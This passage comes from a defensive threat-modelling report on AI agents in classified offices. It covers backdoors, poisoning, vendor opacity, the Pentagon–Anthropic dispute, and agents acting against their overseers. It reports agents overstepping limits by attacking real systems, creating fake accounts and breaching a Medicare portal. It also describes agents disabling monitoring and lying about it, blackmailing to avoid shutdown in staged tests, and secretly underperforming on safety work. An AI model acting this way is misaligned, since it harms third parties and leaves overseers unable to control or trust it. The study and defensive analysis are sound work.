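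These methods need access to the model's internal activity, which most commercial vendors do not give customers. An office buying a closed model should ask for the right to have an independent evaluator run such tests on the vendor's premises, against the release whose hash appears in the manifest.

### What the undetectability proofs cover

Better detectors may not solve the problem, because some backdoors are provably undetectable. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves this for classifiers, which are models that sort inputs into categories.

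One proof shows that an attacker can hide a backdoor in any classifier from testers who can only submit inputs and read the answers. The backdoor is a hidden check for a digital signature. Anyone with the secret key can slightly change an input so that it carries a valid signature, and the model then gives the answer the attacker wants. Without the key, no efficient tester can find even one input on which the backdoored model differs from the original. The proof assumes that nobody can forge the signatures, an assumption that ordinary internet security also relies on.

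The other result applies even if the tester has the full model and its training data, but only for two simple kinds of model, random Fourier features and networks with one hidden layer of random units. The attacker follows the normal training procedure and tampers only with the random numbers it uses. Telling the backdoored model from a clean one would then require solving a problem that cryptographers believe is infeasible. For Fourier features this is a lattice problem, and for the one-hidden-layer networks it is related to finding a planted cluster in a random graph.

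The two proofs rule out a general test that could certify any model as clean. Neither shows that someone has hidden such a backdoor in a commercial language model, or that every backdoor is undetectable.

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) identifies a limit on outside attackers whose secret rule reaches the model only through the labels on poisoned training examples. If training can teach the model the rule, a defender with as many labelled examples can learn it by running the same training, and training cannot install a rule that is too hard to learn. Experiments on four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters were consistent with the proof, and no backdoor in them was both effective and impossible to recover.

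The defender still needs inputs known to trigger the backdoor, and an office that has never had an incident has none. Attackers who can edit the weights or control the randomness of training are also not bound by this limit. An intelligence service that can only publish web pages is therefore more restricted than one with a recruit on the vendor's staff, and the threat model should list them separately.

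Since tests cannot rule out a backdoor, the team should consider what the example agent could do if one were triggered. Controls outside the model, such as a fixed plan, a list of permitted recipients and label checks, work regardless of why the model misbehaves. The office can also run a sample of reports through a model from another developer and investigate disagreements. This would expose many backdoors that affect summaries, though both models could share a backdoor if they were trained on the same poisoned pages.

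### Malicious tools and connectors

A tampered tool can harm the office even if the model is sound. A search service, for instance, could copy the example agent's queries or leave out reports about one ship.

ASD's ACSC and its partner agencies warn of "squatting", in which an attacker publishes a tool with the same name as a legitimate one, or a very similar name. They also note that agents more often choose tools with persuasive descriptions, and that some tools load new packages while they run. The model reads a tool's description in every task that offers the tool, so a hostile sentence there has more influence than one in a single report.

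An air gap stops tools from fetching packages directly from the internet, but many isolated networks keep an internal copy of a public package library, and a bad package can arrive with the next refresh. The office should fix the version of each tool and package, record its hash in the signed manifest, and turn off loading at run time. Each tool should also have its own account with only the access it needs.

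Monitoring software can look for signs of tampered tools, such as unusually large outputs or long delays. Sanna (2025), in *Cross-LLM Generalization of Behavioral Backdoor Detection in AI Agent Supply Chains*, trained detectors on records from agents built on six different models. Some of the agents had tools that secretly logged the data they handled. A detector was 92.7% accurate on the model it had trained on and 49.2% accurate on the others, which is no better than guessing. Accuracy reached 90.6% when a detector was trained on all six models and given the name of the one it was monitoring. The attacks were simulated and did not try to avoid detection, so accuracy against real attacks would probably be lower. An office that changes vendors, as the Pentagon did with Anthropic, should assume that its detectors have stopped working until it has retrained and tested them.

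### Code promoted from a lower network

A model on an unclassified network can affect a classified network without being installed on it. Staff can promote software from NIPRNet, an unclassified network, by moving the tested version up to an isolated network. If a coding agent wrote the software, any flaws the agent introduced may move with it.

Some backdoored models write vulnerable code only when a trigger appears, and researchers now use such models as a standard test for detectors. In an attack on the department, the trigger might be the name of a defence project, so the model would write sound code for the vendor's testers and every other customer. The vulnerability could be as small as a missing access check, which looks like an ordinary mistake.

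Import filters screen for malware, so they will not stop code with a subtle flaw. The team should therefore draw a trust boundary between the two networks and list everyone who can influence the code on the lower one. That includes the coding model's vendor, whoever wrote the packages and documents the agent read, and anyone with stolen credentials.

Several controls follow from this:

- Staff promote source code and build the program inside the enclave, so that reviewers read the same code that will run.
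- Each change carries a signed record of the person responsible and the model version that wrote it. If a vendor later reports a flaw in that version, the office can find the affected code.
- A person who did not work with the agent reviews every change to logins, access checks, logs or release filters. A model from another developer can review the rest.
- The promoted program runs with few permissions and cannot write to folders whose contents staff later release.

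Human review limits how much code an office can safely promote. If a coding agent produces 10,000 lines a day and a careful reviewer covers 300 lines an hour, one day's output takes about 33 hours to review. The office can keep up only if it promotes less code or confines full review to the parts that protect secrets. It should not shorten the review to match the agent's speed.

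## What the vendor does not disclose

An office can check that it is running the file the vendor signed, but the vendor still knows far more about that file. Vendor opacity is the government's inability to see how a vendor built, changed or operates a model. It leaves the team unable to say which attacks and failures are possible, though it is not itself an attack.

### Nine gaps in what a buyer can see

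The last column of the table gives the least evidence a reviewer should accept. For some gaps, even that evidence only narrows the question.

| What the buyer cannot see | Threat it can hide | Least evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Poisoned documents from the public web | A list of sources and filters, and a right to search the data for given text |
| Fine-tuning aims | A model rewarded for confident answers, which drops words such as "unconfirmed" | The written goals and scoring rules, with test results from before and after |
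| System prompts | Vendor instructions that conflict with the office's own | The full text of every prompt in use, listed in the signed manifest |
| Refusal rules | An agent that stops work on weapons reports during a crisis | The written rules, and the refusal rate on the office's own tasks |
| Subcontractors | A compromised firm that handles weights or fault reports | Each firm's name, role and access, with notice of changes |
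| Staff access | An insider who alters a release | The roles that can change the weights, and the access log for this release |
| Monitoring | Copies of protected text, or a filter that can block an answer | A description of what the monitor records, sends and blocks, confirmed by a network test |
| Incidents | A theft of weights, or a flaw the vendor is still investigating | A signed list of past incidents and a deadline for reporting new ones |
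| Planned changes | The withdrawal of a model, or a new version that behaves differently | A dated schedule with time to retest |

The office can test refusals and monitoring itself. A model that works well for most customers may still refuse a specialist's routine requests. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the general commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic then worked with the government to fix this, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). If the example agent refused one report in 1,000, it would leave two unread every day. At that rate, testers would need about 3,000 realistic reports for a 95% chance of seeing at least one refusal.

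Training data is the hardest gap to close. Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor with 250 documents. If those 250 were in a vendor's dataset of a billion documents, a random sample of 10,000 would have about a 0.25% chance of including any of them. A right to search the data is more useful than a right to sample it, because the office can look for text that researchers have already linked to an attack.

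### How much vendors publish

Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models scores AI developers on 100 indicators of public disclosure. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025), covers 13 companies. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Companies disclosed least about training data, computing power, and how people use their models after release.

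The fall does not prove that each company became more secretive, because Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) used stricter versions of several indicators and scored four companies, including xAI, for the first time.

The scores are a rough guide for a defence buyer. The models on GenAI.mil come from Google, OpenAI and xAI, but the index assessed Gemini 2.5, o3 and Grok 3, which newer models have since replaced. The index also covers only what companies tell the public. A vendor may tell a cleared customer more, and a government version may have different prompts and refusal rules. The office can ask the vendor to answer the index's 100 questions about the exact release it is buying.

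### The Pentagon and Anthropic

#### The contract terms

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, and the defence department has used Claude Gov, a version for national security customers, since March 2025. Anthropic's terms for the department always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025, during talks about adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the department asked for a contract that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept those two.

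Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that AI enables forms of surveillance that existing law did not anticipate. The department held that a supplier should not limit the military beyond what the law requires. The department has said it does not intend to use Claude for either purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*.

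On 24 February 2026, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. He said that if it refused, he would either designate it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. He signed the formal determination on 3 March. The department's chief information officer then gave staff 180 days to remove Anthropic's products.

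#### The fear of a refusal in combat

Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the talks, traced his concern to the US raid on Venezuela in January 2026. Anthropic asked Palantir, the defence software company that hosted Claude on classified networks, whether the military had used the model in the raid. Anthropic called the question routine, but the Pentagon and Palantir took it as a possible threat to their access. Claude was then the only model authorised for classified work. Ma (2026), in *Top Pentagon official recalls the ‘whoa moment’*, quotes Michael asking what would happen if "some guardrail picked up, some refusal happened" in the next fight.

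Michael's memo supporting the designation argued that Anthropic could disable or alter the model during an operation, and that the department would be running a "black box" with possible hidden biases or backdoors. He later added that Anthropic's leaders had told the department in December 2025 that it would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the limits. The court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond its usage policy.

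The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supported the government in court, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a vendor's power to withhold or alter critical technology can endanger operations even if the vendor has no wish to sabotage them.

#### What Anthropic can change after deployment

Anthropic told the court that once it supplies the model, it cannot access, alter or shut down the deployed model, or read the department's prompts. The model does not change by itself, and a new version has to replace the old one completely. Claude Gov has a monitor that records risk scores, but Anthropic cannot see them and the monitor cannot block anything. The two disputed limits existed only in the contract.

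The government did not rebut this evidence. It later told the court that real-time access was not its "true concern" and argued instead that Anthropic might deliver a "poisoned" new version. It also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box model.

The official worry combined four events that a threat model should treat separately.

| Event | Could Anthropic cause it? | Main control |
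|---|---|---|
| Remote shut-off | No, on the unrebutted evidence | Run the model inside and block outside connections |
| Built-in refusal | Yes, through training before delivery | Test realistic tasks and keep a second model |
| Harmful new version | Yes, as any vendor could | Compare versions and keep the old one |
| Withdrawal of supply | Yes, by ending the contract | Secure the right to keep using the model, and prepare a second vendor |

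Anthropic's evidence answers the first concern but not the other three. The judge noted that the record contained no explanation of why the department's own testing would miss hidden biases. One reason, from research on backdoors, is that ordinary tests rarely include a trigger the testers don't know about. The department's fear of a poisoned version was therefore technically sound. But the same risk applies equally to Google, OpenAI and xAI, and the department singled out Anthropic because it no longer trusted the company.

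#### Two rulings

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, and each went to a different court.

| Law | Court | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Federal district court in San Francisco | Struck down on 27 August 2026 |
| 41 U.S.C. § 4713 | Federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit | Upheld by two votes to one on 25 September 2026 |

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public statements and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. She ruled that § 3252 covers covert sabotage by an adversary, not an open dispute over contract terms. The law also required the department to discuss milder measures, which it had not done. Michael wrote the risk assessment while negotiating with the company, although the rules assign that job to the under secretary for intelligence. On 4 March, a day after the formal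 determination, he emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close". Lin also blocked the government-wide ban and the order to contractors, but said the department was free to choose its own AI vendor.

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the D.C. Circuit majority found "ample support" for the department's view that Claude presented a national security risk in its systems. The majority also rejected the claim of retaliation. Judge Karen Henderson dissented. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas on the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail. A built-in refusal could have the same effect without remote access.

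On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed the case as ongoing in mid-November. Morse (2026) expected the full court to take the case, because it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). The designation under § 4713 stands for now.

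#### The move to other vendors

On 10 September, about six months after the removal order, Michael said that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other vendors. Work on Palantir's Maven Smart System, which the military uses for intelligence and targeting, had moved months earlier. According to Vincent, Michael told reporters that users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found Grok faster than both, but Michael gave no measurements.

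Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* reports that installing a replacement for Claude takes minutes, while security approvals and changes to connected software take far longer. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official, warned that in the first weeks users would keep checking for Claude's usual mistakes while the new model made different ones. If the example agent were out of service for 180 days, 360,000 reports would arrive in that time.

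#### Lessons for a threat model

Michael called the department's reliance on one model a mistake, whatever the merits of the dispute. A threat model should therefore list the loss of the supplier as a separate threat, without assuming that the supplier causes it. Users lost access to Claude because of an order from their own government. A bankruptcy, a court ruling or a sanctions decision could have the same effect.

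An official responsible for a mission has good reason to reject limits that a company could apply unpredictably, and may press the supplier to loosen its safeguards. But training a model to refuse less can also make it less resistant to a malicious user, such as an analyst who asks the example agent to compile a list of sources. The office should ask for narrow exceptions, then repeat its tests for misuse and hostile instructions. Even if the contract permits "any lawful use", the model may still refuse some lawful requests.

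Vendors are also likely to disclose fewer of a model's limits if they expect to be punished for doing so. Buyers of autonomous weapons need information like Amodei's statement that Claude was not reliable enough for such use. Hegseth replied that other vendors had never raised such concerns, which could mean that their models are more reliable or that the vendors prefer not to speak. In its request for a rehearing, Anthropic argued that the ruling puts companies at risk for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

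The department wants some safeguards too. In June, Michael said that AI companies have a responsibility to be careful with models that could become weapons (Stassis, 2026, *AI companies have a responsibility to safeguard models against exploitation*). The vendor and the office can reduce the conflict by agreeing in writing, before purchase, on what the model will refuse and who can change that.

### Ways to reduce opacity and dependence

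Under weight escrow, an independent holder keeps a sealed copy of the weights and releases it to the office after an event listed in the contract, such as the vendor's bankruptcy or withdrawal. The deposit should include the adapters, settings and serving software. Staff should restore it on spare machines once a year, because an untested copy may not run. If the example agent's model runs inside the enclave, the office already has the weights and mainly needs a licence to keep using them. An escrowed model becomes outdated, and older models are usually easier to hijack.

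On-site inspection lets cleared reviewers read records that the vendor will not send out, such as training goals and access logs. The reviewers should choose which records to read. A company's security clearance is no substitute for inspection, because the vetting covers the company's people and premises and does not establish how its model will behave. Anthropic, for example, received a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of such vetting.

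Independent evaluation means that someone other than the vendor chooses the tests, runs them and reports the results directly to the office. Testing for Claude Gov already worked partly this way. Cloud providers and the department tested each new model, and Anthropic neither ran nor supervised the tests. The evaluator needs enough time and access to the model's internal activity, or the results will show little more than that the model behaves well on familiar questions.

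The vendor should give notice of changes early enough for the office to retest. The notice should cover changes to prompts, filters, routing and subcontractors as well as new weights. The office also needs the right to stay on the old version while it tests the new one.

Audit rights let the office check the vendor's promises against records. The contract should name the records, extend the right to subcontractors and allow an extra audit after an incident. The office and the vendor must report problems to each other, because a vendor that cannot see into an enclave will not otherwise know that its model failed there.

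A second vendor is useful only if the office keeps its model ready for use. The example agent's office could send 100 of its 2,000 daily reports through the second model, so that staff learn its faults and keep its prompts up to date. The model also needs its own authorisation before an emergency. If each service were down 1% of the time and the failures were independent, both would be down at once for less than an hour a year. The failures would not be independent if both vendors relied on the same cloud provider or were covered by the same government order.

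### What procurement rules require

US rules call for more disclosure than they once did, but the main rules for civilian agencies do not cover many sensitive systems. In April 2025, the White House budget office issued memorandum M-25-22, which told agencies to guard against dependence on one vendor and to bar vendors from training commercial AI on non-public government data without consent. The memorandum does not cover AI that an agency buys as part of a national security system, so an intelligence office has to write equivalent terms into its own contract.

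For language models, a second memorandum, M-26-04 of December 2025, requires agencies to obtain at least the vendor's acceptable use policy, a summary document such as a model card, guidance for users, and a way to report bad outputs. The executive order behind it directs agencies to avoid, where practicable, demanding model weights, and allows exceptions for national security systems. The required documents would reveal something about the vendor's refusal rules but little about staff access, subcontractors or incidents.

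The Defense Department's own rule is broader on use than on disclosure. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered that every contract for AI services include "any lawful use" language. The 72-hour reporting duty for defence contractors may not cover a flaw in a model that involves no break-in, so the contract should define a model incident. For the example agent, it could include:

- any newly discovered backdoor, or a method that reliably hijacks the model;
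- any unauthorised change to the weights, prompts or filters;
- any sharp rise in refusals or errors on the office's test set;
- any loss or theft of the weights.

The closest allied equivalent is a set of model contract clauses for public buyers in the European Union, which the European Commission's network of buyers updated in March 2025. The version for high-risk AI requires the supplier to provide technical documentation and cooperate with audits. The clauses are voluntary, and the EU's AI Act does not apply to systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. A European defence office could still copy the audit clause into its own contracts.

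### Whether holding the weights removes opacity

Keeping a model's weights gives an office control over the model but helps much less with understanding it. Some offices prefer models whose weights they can keep because they believe nothing about the model is then hidden.

An office that runs the weights on its own machines controls four of the nine items: the system prompt, monitoring, access to the running model, and the timing of changes. It can measure refusals but cannot list every condition that causes one. It knows which subcontractors run the model but may not know which ones helped build it. It can learn almost nothing from the weights about the training data, the aims of fine-tuning or the vendor's past incidents.

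Weights are hard to interpret because no single number stands for a rule such as "refuse questions about missiles". Behaviour depends on billions of numbers in combination, and researchers can trace only parts of it. Even full access to the weights may not expose a backdoor, as Goldwasser and colleagues proved for some simple models. When Claude ran on the department's networks, Anthropic could not reach the deployed model, but the department still could not rule out hidden behaviour.

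Holding the weights rules out remote shut-off and silent updates, and it lets independent evaluators run tests that a vendor's interface does not permit. The threat model should account for these benefits and still list hidden behaviour as a residual risk.

### The vendors' replies

Vendors object that training methods and data sources are trade secrets, and that rivals would gain from copying them. This is a good reason not to publish them, but vendors could still show them to a few cleared reviewers who work on the vendor's premises and take no copies. IBM's score of 95 suggests that a company can publish a great deal and stay in business, although IBM is not competing to build the most capable model.

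Limited disclosure may also protect customers, because a foreign service that knew the vendor's subcontractors would know which firms to attack. The office still needs the list of subcontractors, since the foreign service may find those firms by other means, but it should protect the list as it protects its own network diagrams.

The argument for withholding details is strongest for defences. Security engineers usually prefer systems that stay secure even when an attacker knows how they work, as good encryption does. Filters against hostile instructions don't meet that standard, so vendors are right to keep exact filter rules and unpatched flaws out of public documents. They can share the details with testers and the results with the authorising official, including how often a determined attacker succeeded.

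None of these replies justifies withholding incidents or planned changes from a customer, since an office that knows about them can protect itself. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) finds that vendors increasingly share information privately, and warns that private disclosure alone cannot create public accountability. A government buyer may benefit from this private sharing, but only if its contract entitles it to the information. If a vendor still refuses, the team should record the missing item, the threat it could hide and the control that would limit the damage. The authorising official can then accept or reject the risk knowingly.

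## Harmful actions the agent takes on its own

An agent can harm an office even if nobody has attacked the agent, planted a backdoor in it or lied about how it works. It may make a mistake, keep trying after it should have stopped, read an instruction more broadly than its author meant, or work towards something the office never asked for. The threat model should therefore list the agent itself as a source of harm.

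### The insider-risk argument

In their memo, Pistillo and colleagues argue that an AI agent is comparable to a human insider because it can have authorised access and can take actions that could damage national security, intentionally or not.

An agent meets the first condition once the office gives it credentials. The memo's evidence for the second is research in which models disclosed information without their operators' knowledge, sabotaged tasks, tried to copy their own weights and secretly gained access to restricted tools. Mistakes count too, since US rules treat an accidental release, or "spill", as an unauthorised disclosure. The memo's human cases include Terry Childs, an engineer who denied San Francisco administrative control over parts of its network. An agent with administrator rights could cause the same damage by changing a few passwords.

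Most existing insider programmes refer to "a person" or "personnel", so their duties to vet, monitor and report may not cover agents. Pistillo and colleagues suggest that an AI model may therefore pose a higher risk than an employee with the same access, because an insider programme already monitors the employee. Three of the four authors work at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception and so has an interest in the testing they recommend, but readers can check the gap in coverage by reading the programmes' rules.

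### How agents differ from human insiders

The memo calls the two kinds of insider risk "functionally indistinguishable", which is true of the damage they do but less true of their causes and the controls against them. A source's name in the wrong inbox, for example, is equally dangerous whoever sent it.

| | Human insider | Agent | What changes for the office |
|---|---|---|---|
| History | Investigators check debts, foreign contacts and past conduct | There is no private life to check | Tests have to do the work of vetting |
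| Copies | Each person is different | Thousands of agents may run the same weights | One failure is a warning about all of them |
| Deterrence | Prison, dismissal or loss of clearance | The law cannot punish it | The office has to block harmful actions in advance |
| Records | A person can memorise a secret or carry papers home | Every tool call passes through the harness | Logging is easier |
| Speed | Copying files takes hours or years | The example agent reads 2,000 reports a day | Alarms have to work within minutes |

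Running many copies of the same model makes the biggest difference. Suppose a model took a harmful action once in a million tasks, and the 100,000 agents created on GenAI.mil each used it for ten tasks a day. The department would average one harmful action a day, all from the same fault. ASD's ACSC and its partner agencies suggest using redundant agents to validate each other's outputs, but two copies of one model may make the same mistake, so the second agent should use another developer's model.

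The agencies also warn that an agent's logs can be so large and repetitive that the important entries are hard to find. Some differences between agents and human staff make the office's job easier, though. Testers can put the same model in the same situation a thousand times, which is impossible with a job applicant, and an agent on an isolated network cannot contact a foreign handler.

### Real events

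#### The AISI incident of July 2026

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models' hacking ability by setting them challenges on simulated networks. In July 2026 it ran one exercise 122 times with seven models. It left internet access on and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. In ten runs, agents took action against real people and organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. Nine of these were among the 43 runs with Claude Mythos 5, as Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms. The tenth involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

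The agents' task was to retrieve a protected piece of data from the simulated network. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it. When someone publicly challenged the code, Mythos 5 edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. One agent left messages and accounts that later agents found and used. A human maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

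The unsanctioned activity began on 25 July. An alert about unusual network traffic revealed it on 28 July, and AISI stopped every run within an hour. In three days, the example agent would read about 6,000 reports.

AISI concluded that the agents were trying to complete their task. The task was hard, and in some runs a faulty prompt implied that it had no permitted solution. Nobody had told the agents to avoid deceiving people. However, agents acted outside their scope even in some runs where they had the instructions they needed.

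Anthropic has described four similar cases from tests built by one of its partners. The instructions said that Claude was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet, and it entered real companies' systems. Anthropic then used Claude to review 9.2 million transcripts that an earlier scan had flagged, and found no other case as severe.

#### The Medicare portal

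On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI model entered a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It found a way to run instructions on the server through a public reporting page, without an account or password, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026). In all, it reached four government systems. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the model accessed public and non-public files. The prime minister said that no personal information was believed to have been accessed at that stage, according to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026).

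The access happened during internal training and evaluation, according to OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), in which the company apologises for both the access and its response. OpenAI discovered the activity in mid-August while reviewing old runs. It emailed a general government inbox on 10 September, 84 days after the access. The agency that runs the portal read the email the next day and told Australia's cyber authorities on 15 September.

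A threat model should class this as an outside attack that nobody ordered, not as an insider case, because the model had no authorised access. An office can suffer such an attack from a company's model even if it has never bought that company's products. Offices should also give AI developers a contact address that someone monitors around the clock.

#### Weakened monitoring at OpenAI

By mid-October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). On 20 October it described two more recent cases, which ABC News covered in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). In both, agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and one agent then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI said the cause could be "benign" over-persistence but that it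 had no satisfying explanation.

These cases are probably the closest to a true insider incident, because the agents seem to have used access they already had. The reported leak through an Accenture contractor's agent would also qualify, though the company disputes it.

### Staged tests

#### Anthropic's agentic misalignment study

In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Anthropic placed 16 models from several developers in fictional companies and gave them email access and a harmless business goal. In the best-known scenario, the agent read emails showing that an executive planned to shut it down that afternoon and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each tried to blackmail the executive in 96% of runs, and GPT-4.1 did so in 80%. In another scenario, the models could leak confidential defence documents to a rival contractor.

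*A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) notes that Opus 4 sometimes acknowledged that harmful actions were unethical and still took them. But the test scenarios gave the models an obvious harmful option and few alternatives, and newer models have since replaced all those tested.

#### Replays of the July incident

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the AISI incident with simulated tools, so the models' actions had no effect outside the test. During long tasks, the harness periodically replaces the full record with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and added up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test.

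Mythos 5 continued the attack in every run, even with all 16 additions. When the researchers asked it about the attack under the same conditions, it usually said that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. When they added a section to the summary saying "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. With so few runs, the true rate could be from about 3% to 31%. Six of the seven models in the replays frequently attacked despite saying, when asked, that an attack would cause harm.

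Mythos 5 often argued that the maintainer was simulated, and many of its reasons were bad. For example, it treated a settings file for AI coding assistants as a sign that the maintainer was an AI. All the clearly invalid reasons supported the conclusion that let the attack continue. Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning" and think training to complete tasks is the likely cause, though they had no access to the training records.

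The team also built 100 simulated hacking challenges, each starting from a summary of failed attempts. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise, and the main reason it gave in its reasoning when it did not.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for stopping short |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
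| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 have the same score, but GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because the attack looked too difficult, so it might go further on a network with weaker defences. A reviewer who sees only the success rates would miss this risk.

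#### Poorer work on safety research

OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (2026) describes a less visible harm, in which an agent underperforms on its assigned work. Staff had seen GPT-6 Astra abandon working solutions and invent obstacles while helping with safety research. OpenAI then gave it matched coding tasks that differed in their stated purpose. The model completed about 10% of the graded items when the work was described as safety research and about 16% when it was described as capabilities research. The older GPT-5.6 Sol had essentially no gap.

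The drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts about the work. OpenAI said openly refusing would arguably have been right for many of these tasks, such as teaching models to evade monitors. Its monitors mostly missed the behaviour. The gap grew during reinforcement learning, but OpenAI did not find the exact cause.

An intelligence office gives its agent many reports on subjects that could raise similar doubts. If the example agent refused to summarise a report on a planned strike, a duty officer could read the original, but if it wrote a thin summary without saying so, nobody would know that anything was missing.

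### How far the tests can be trusted

Staged tests may overstate the danger, because their designers choose the situation and the incentives in it. Pistillo and colleagues accept that behaviour in a laboratory does not show how a deployed model will act. AISI says its design choices partly enabled the July incident.

The figures give this objection some support. In the live exercise, 21% of Mythos 5's runs included an unsanctioned action of any kind. In the simulations, 60% included an attempt to deliver malicious code. The simulations started from failed attempts, which probably explains part of the difference, so an office should not use 60% as an estimate for ordinary work.

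Tests can also understate the danger, because a model may behave better when it recognises that it is being tested. In Anthropic's 2025 study, Opus 4 tried blackmail in 55.1% of runs in which it stated that the situation was real and 6.5% of runs in which it stated that it was being tested. Mythos 5 mentioned that it might be in an alignment test in only 2% of its simulated challenges, while the newer Anthropic models did so far more often. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore cannot tell how much of the improvement since Mythos 5 comes from better behaviour. GPT-6 Astra's 32% may instead be higher than it would be on a real network, because the model stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated.

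A model's claim that its victims are simulated is a weak excuse, since Mythos 5 made the same claim about a real person. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat harmful behaviour as important evidence even when the model claims to be in a simulation.

The real incidents show that agents can take such actions even outside scenarios designed to tempt them, and that the actions can affect real people. But most happened during tests or training, often with safeguards switched off, and AISI found no clear sign of similar activity elsewhere. None is known to have involved an agent that summarises reports on a classified network. The evidence justifies listing the agent as a threat, but it is not enough to estimate how likely the example agent is to take such actions.

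### Four causes and their controls

The same harmful act can have different causes, and a control that works for one may do nothing for another.

| Cause | How it might appear in the example agent | Main control |
|---|---|---|
| Error | A summary names the wrong port | Check each statement against its source report |
| Over-persistence | The document store refuses a search, so the agent tries another account | Close the other routes, limit the number of attempts and let the agent report failure |
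| Misread instruction | An administrator asks for fewer alerts, and the agent turns off a monitor | State the limits of the task and require approval for changes to security settings |
| Conflicting aims | Summaries about weapons leave out more than summaries about shipping | Compare matched tasks, use a second model and allow open refusal |

Over-persistence best describes the July incident. Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, calls this "genie behavior". An office can accidentally encourage it by scoring an agent only on finished tasks. The Five Eyes agencies recommend that agents stop and pass uncertain cases to a person by default, which works only if the office does not count each stop as a failure.

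Clearer wording helps most with misread instructions. The agencies advise operators to write explicit "do-not-do" rules, but a model can ignore even a blunt rule, as it did in 3 of the 25 runs. Wording should never be the only control on an action that must not happen. Approval requests cannot reveal conflicting aims, because an agent can do a permitted task badly without asking for approval.

Investigators can often narrow down the cause by replaying the task on a test system and changing one thing at a time:

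- If the fault comes and goes when nothing has changed, it is probably an error.
- If it stops when the instruction is more precise, the agent probably misread the original.
- If it stops when the task has an easy permitted solution, over-persistence is likely.
- If it depends on the subject or stated purpose of the work, the model may have a conflicting aim.

The office should act without waiting for the diagnosis. OpenAI could not fully explain its own cases, even though it built the models and had their training records.

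### The insider programme applied to an agent

#### Limited access

An agent can receive credentials for one task that expire when the task ends, whereas a person usually keeps the same access for months. Each running copy of an agent should have its own account so that investigators can tell which copy acted. The Five Eyes agencies say that agents must not be able to change their own privileges and a person should review every request to delete logs. The designers or operators, never the agent, should decide which actions need human approval.

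The office can also limit how many documents the agent can access. If the example agent rarely needs more than 20 documents for a summary, the harness can block the twenty-first until someone approves it. This limits the damage from all four causes, including any the office has not diagnosed.

#### Testing before access

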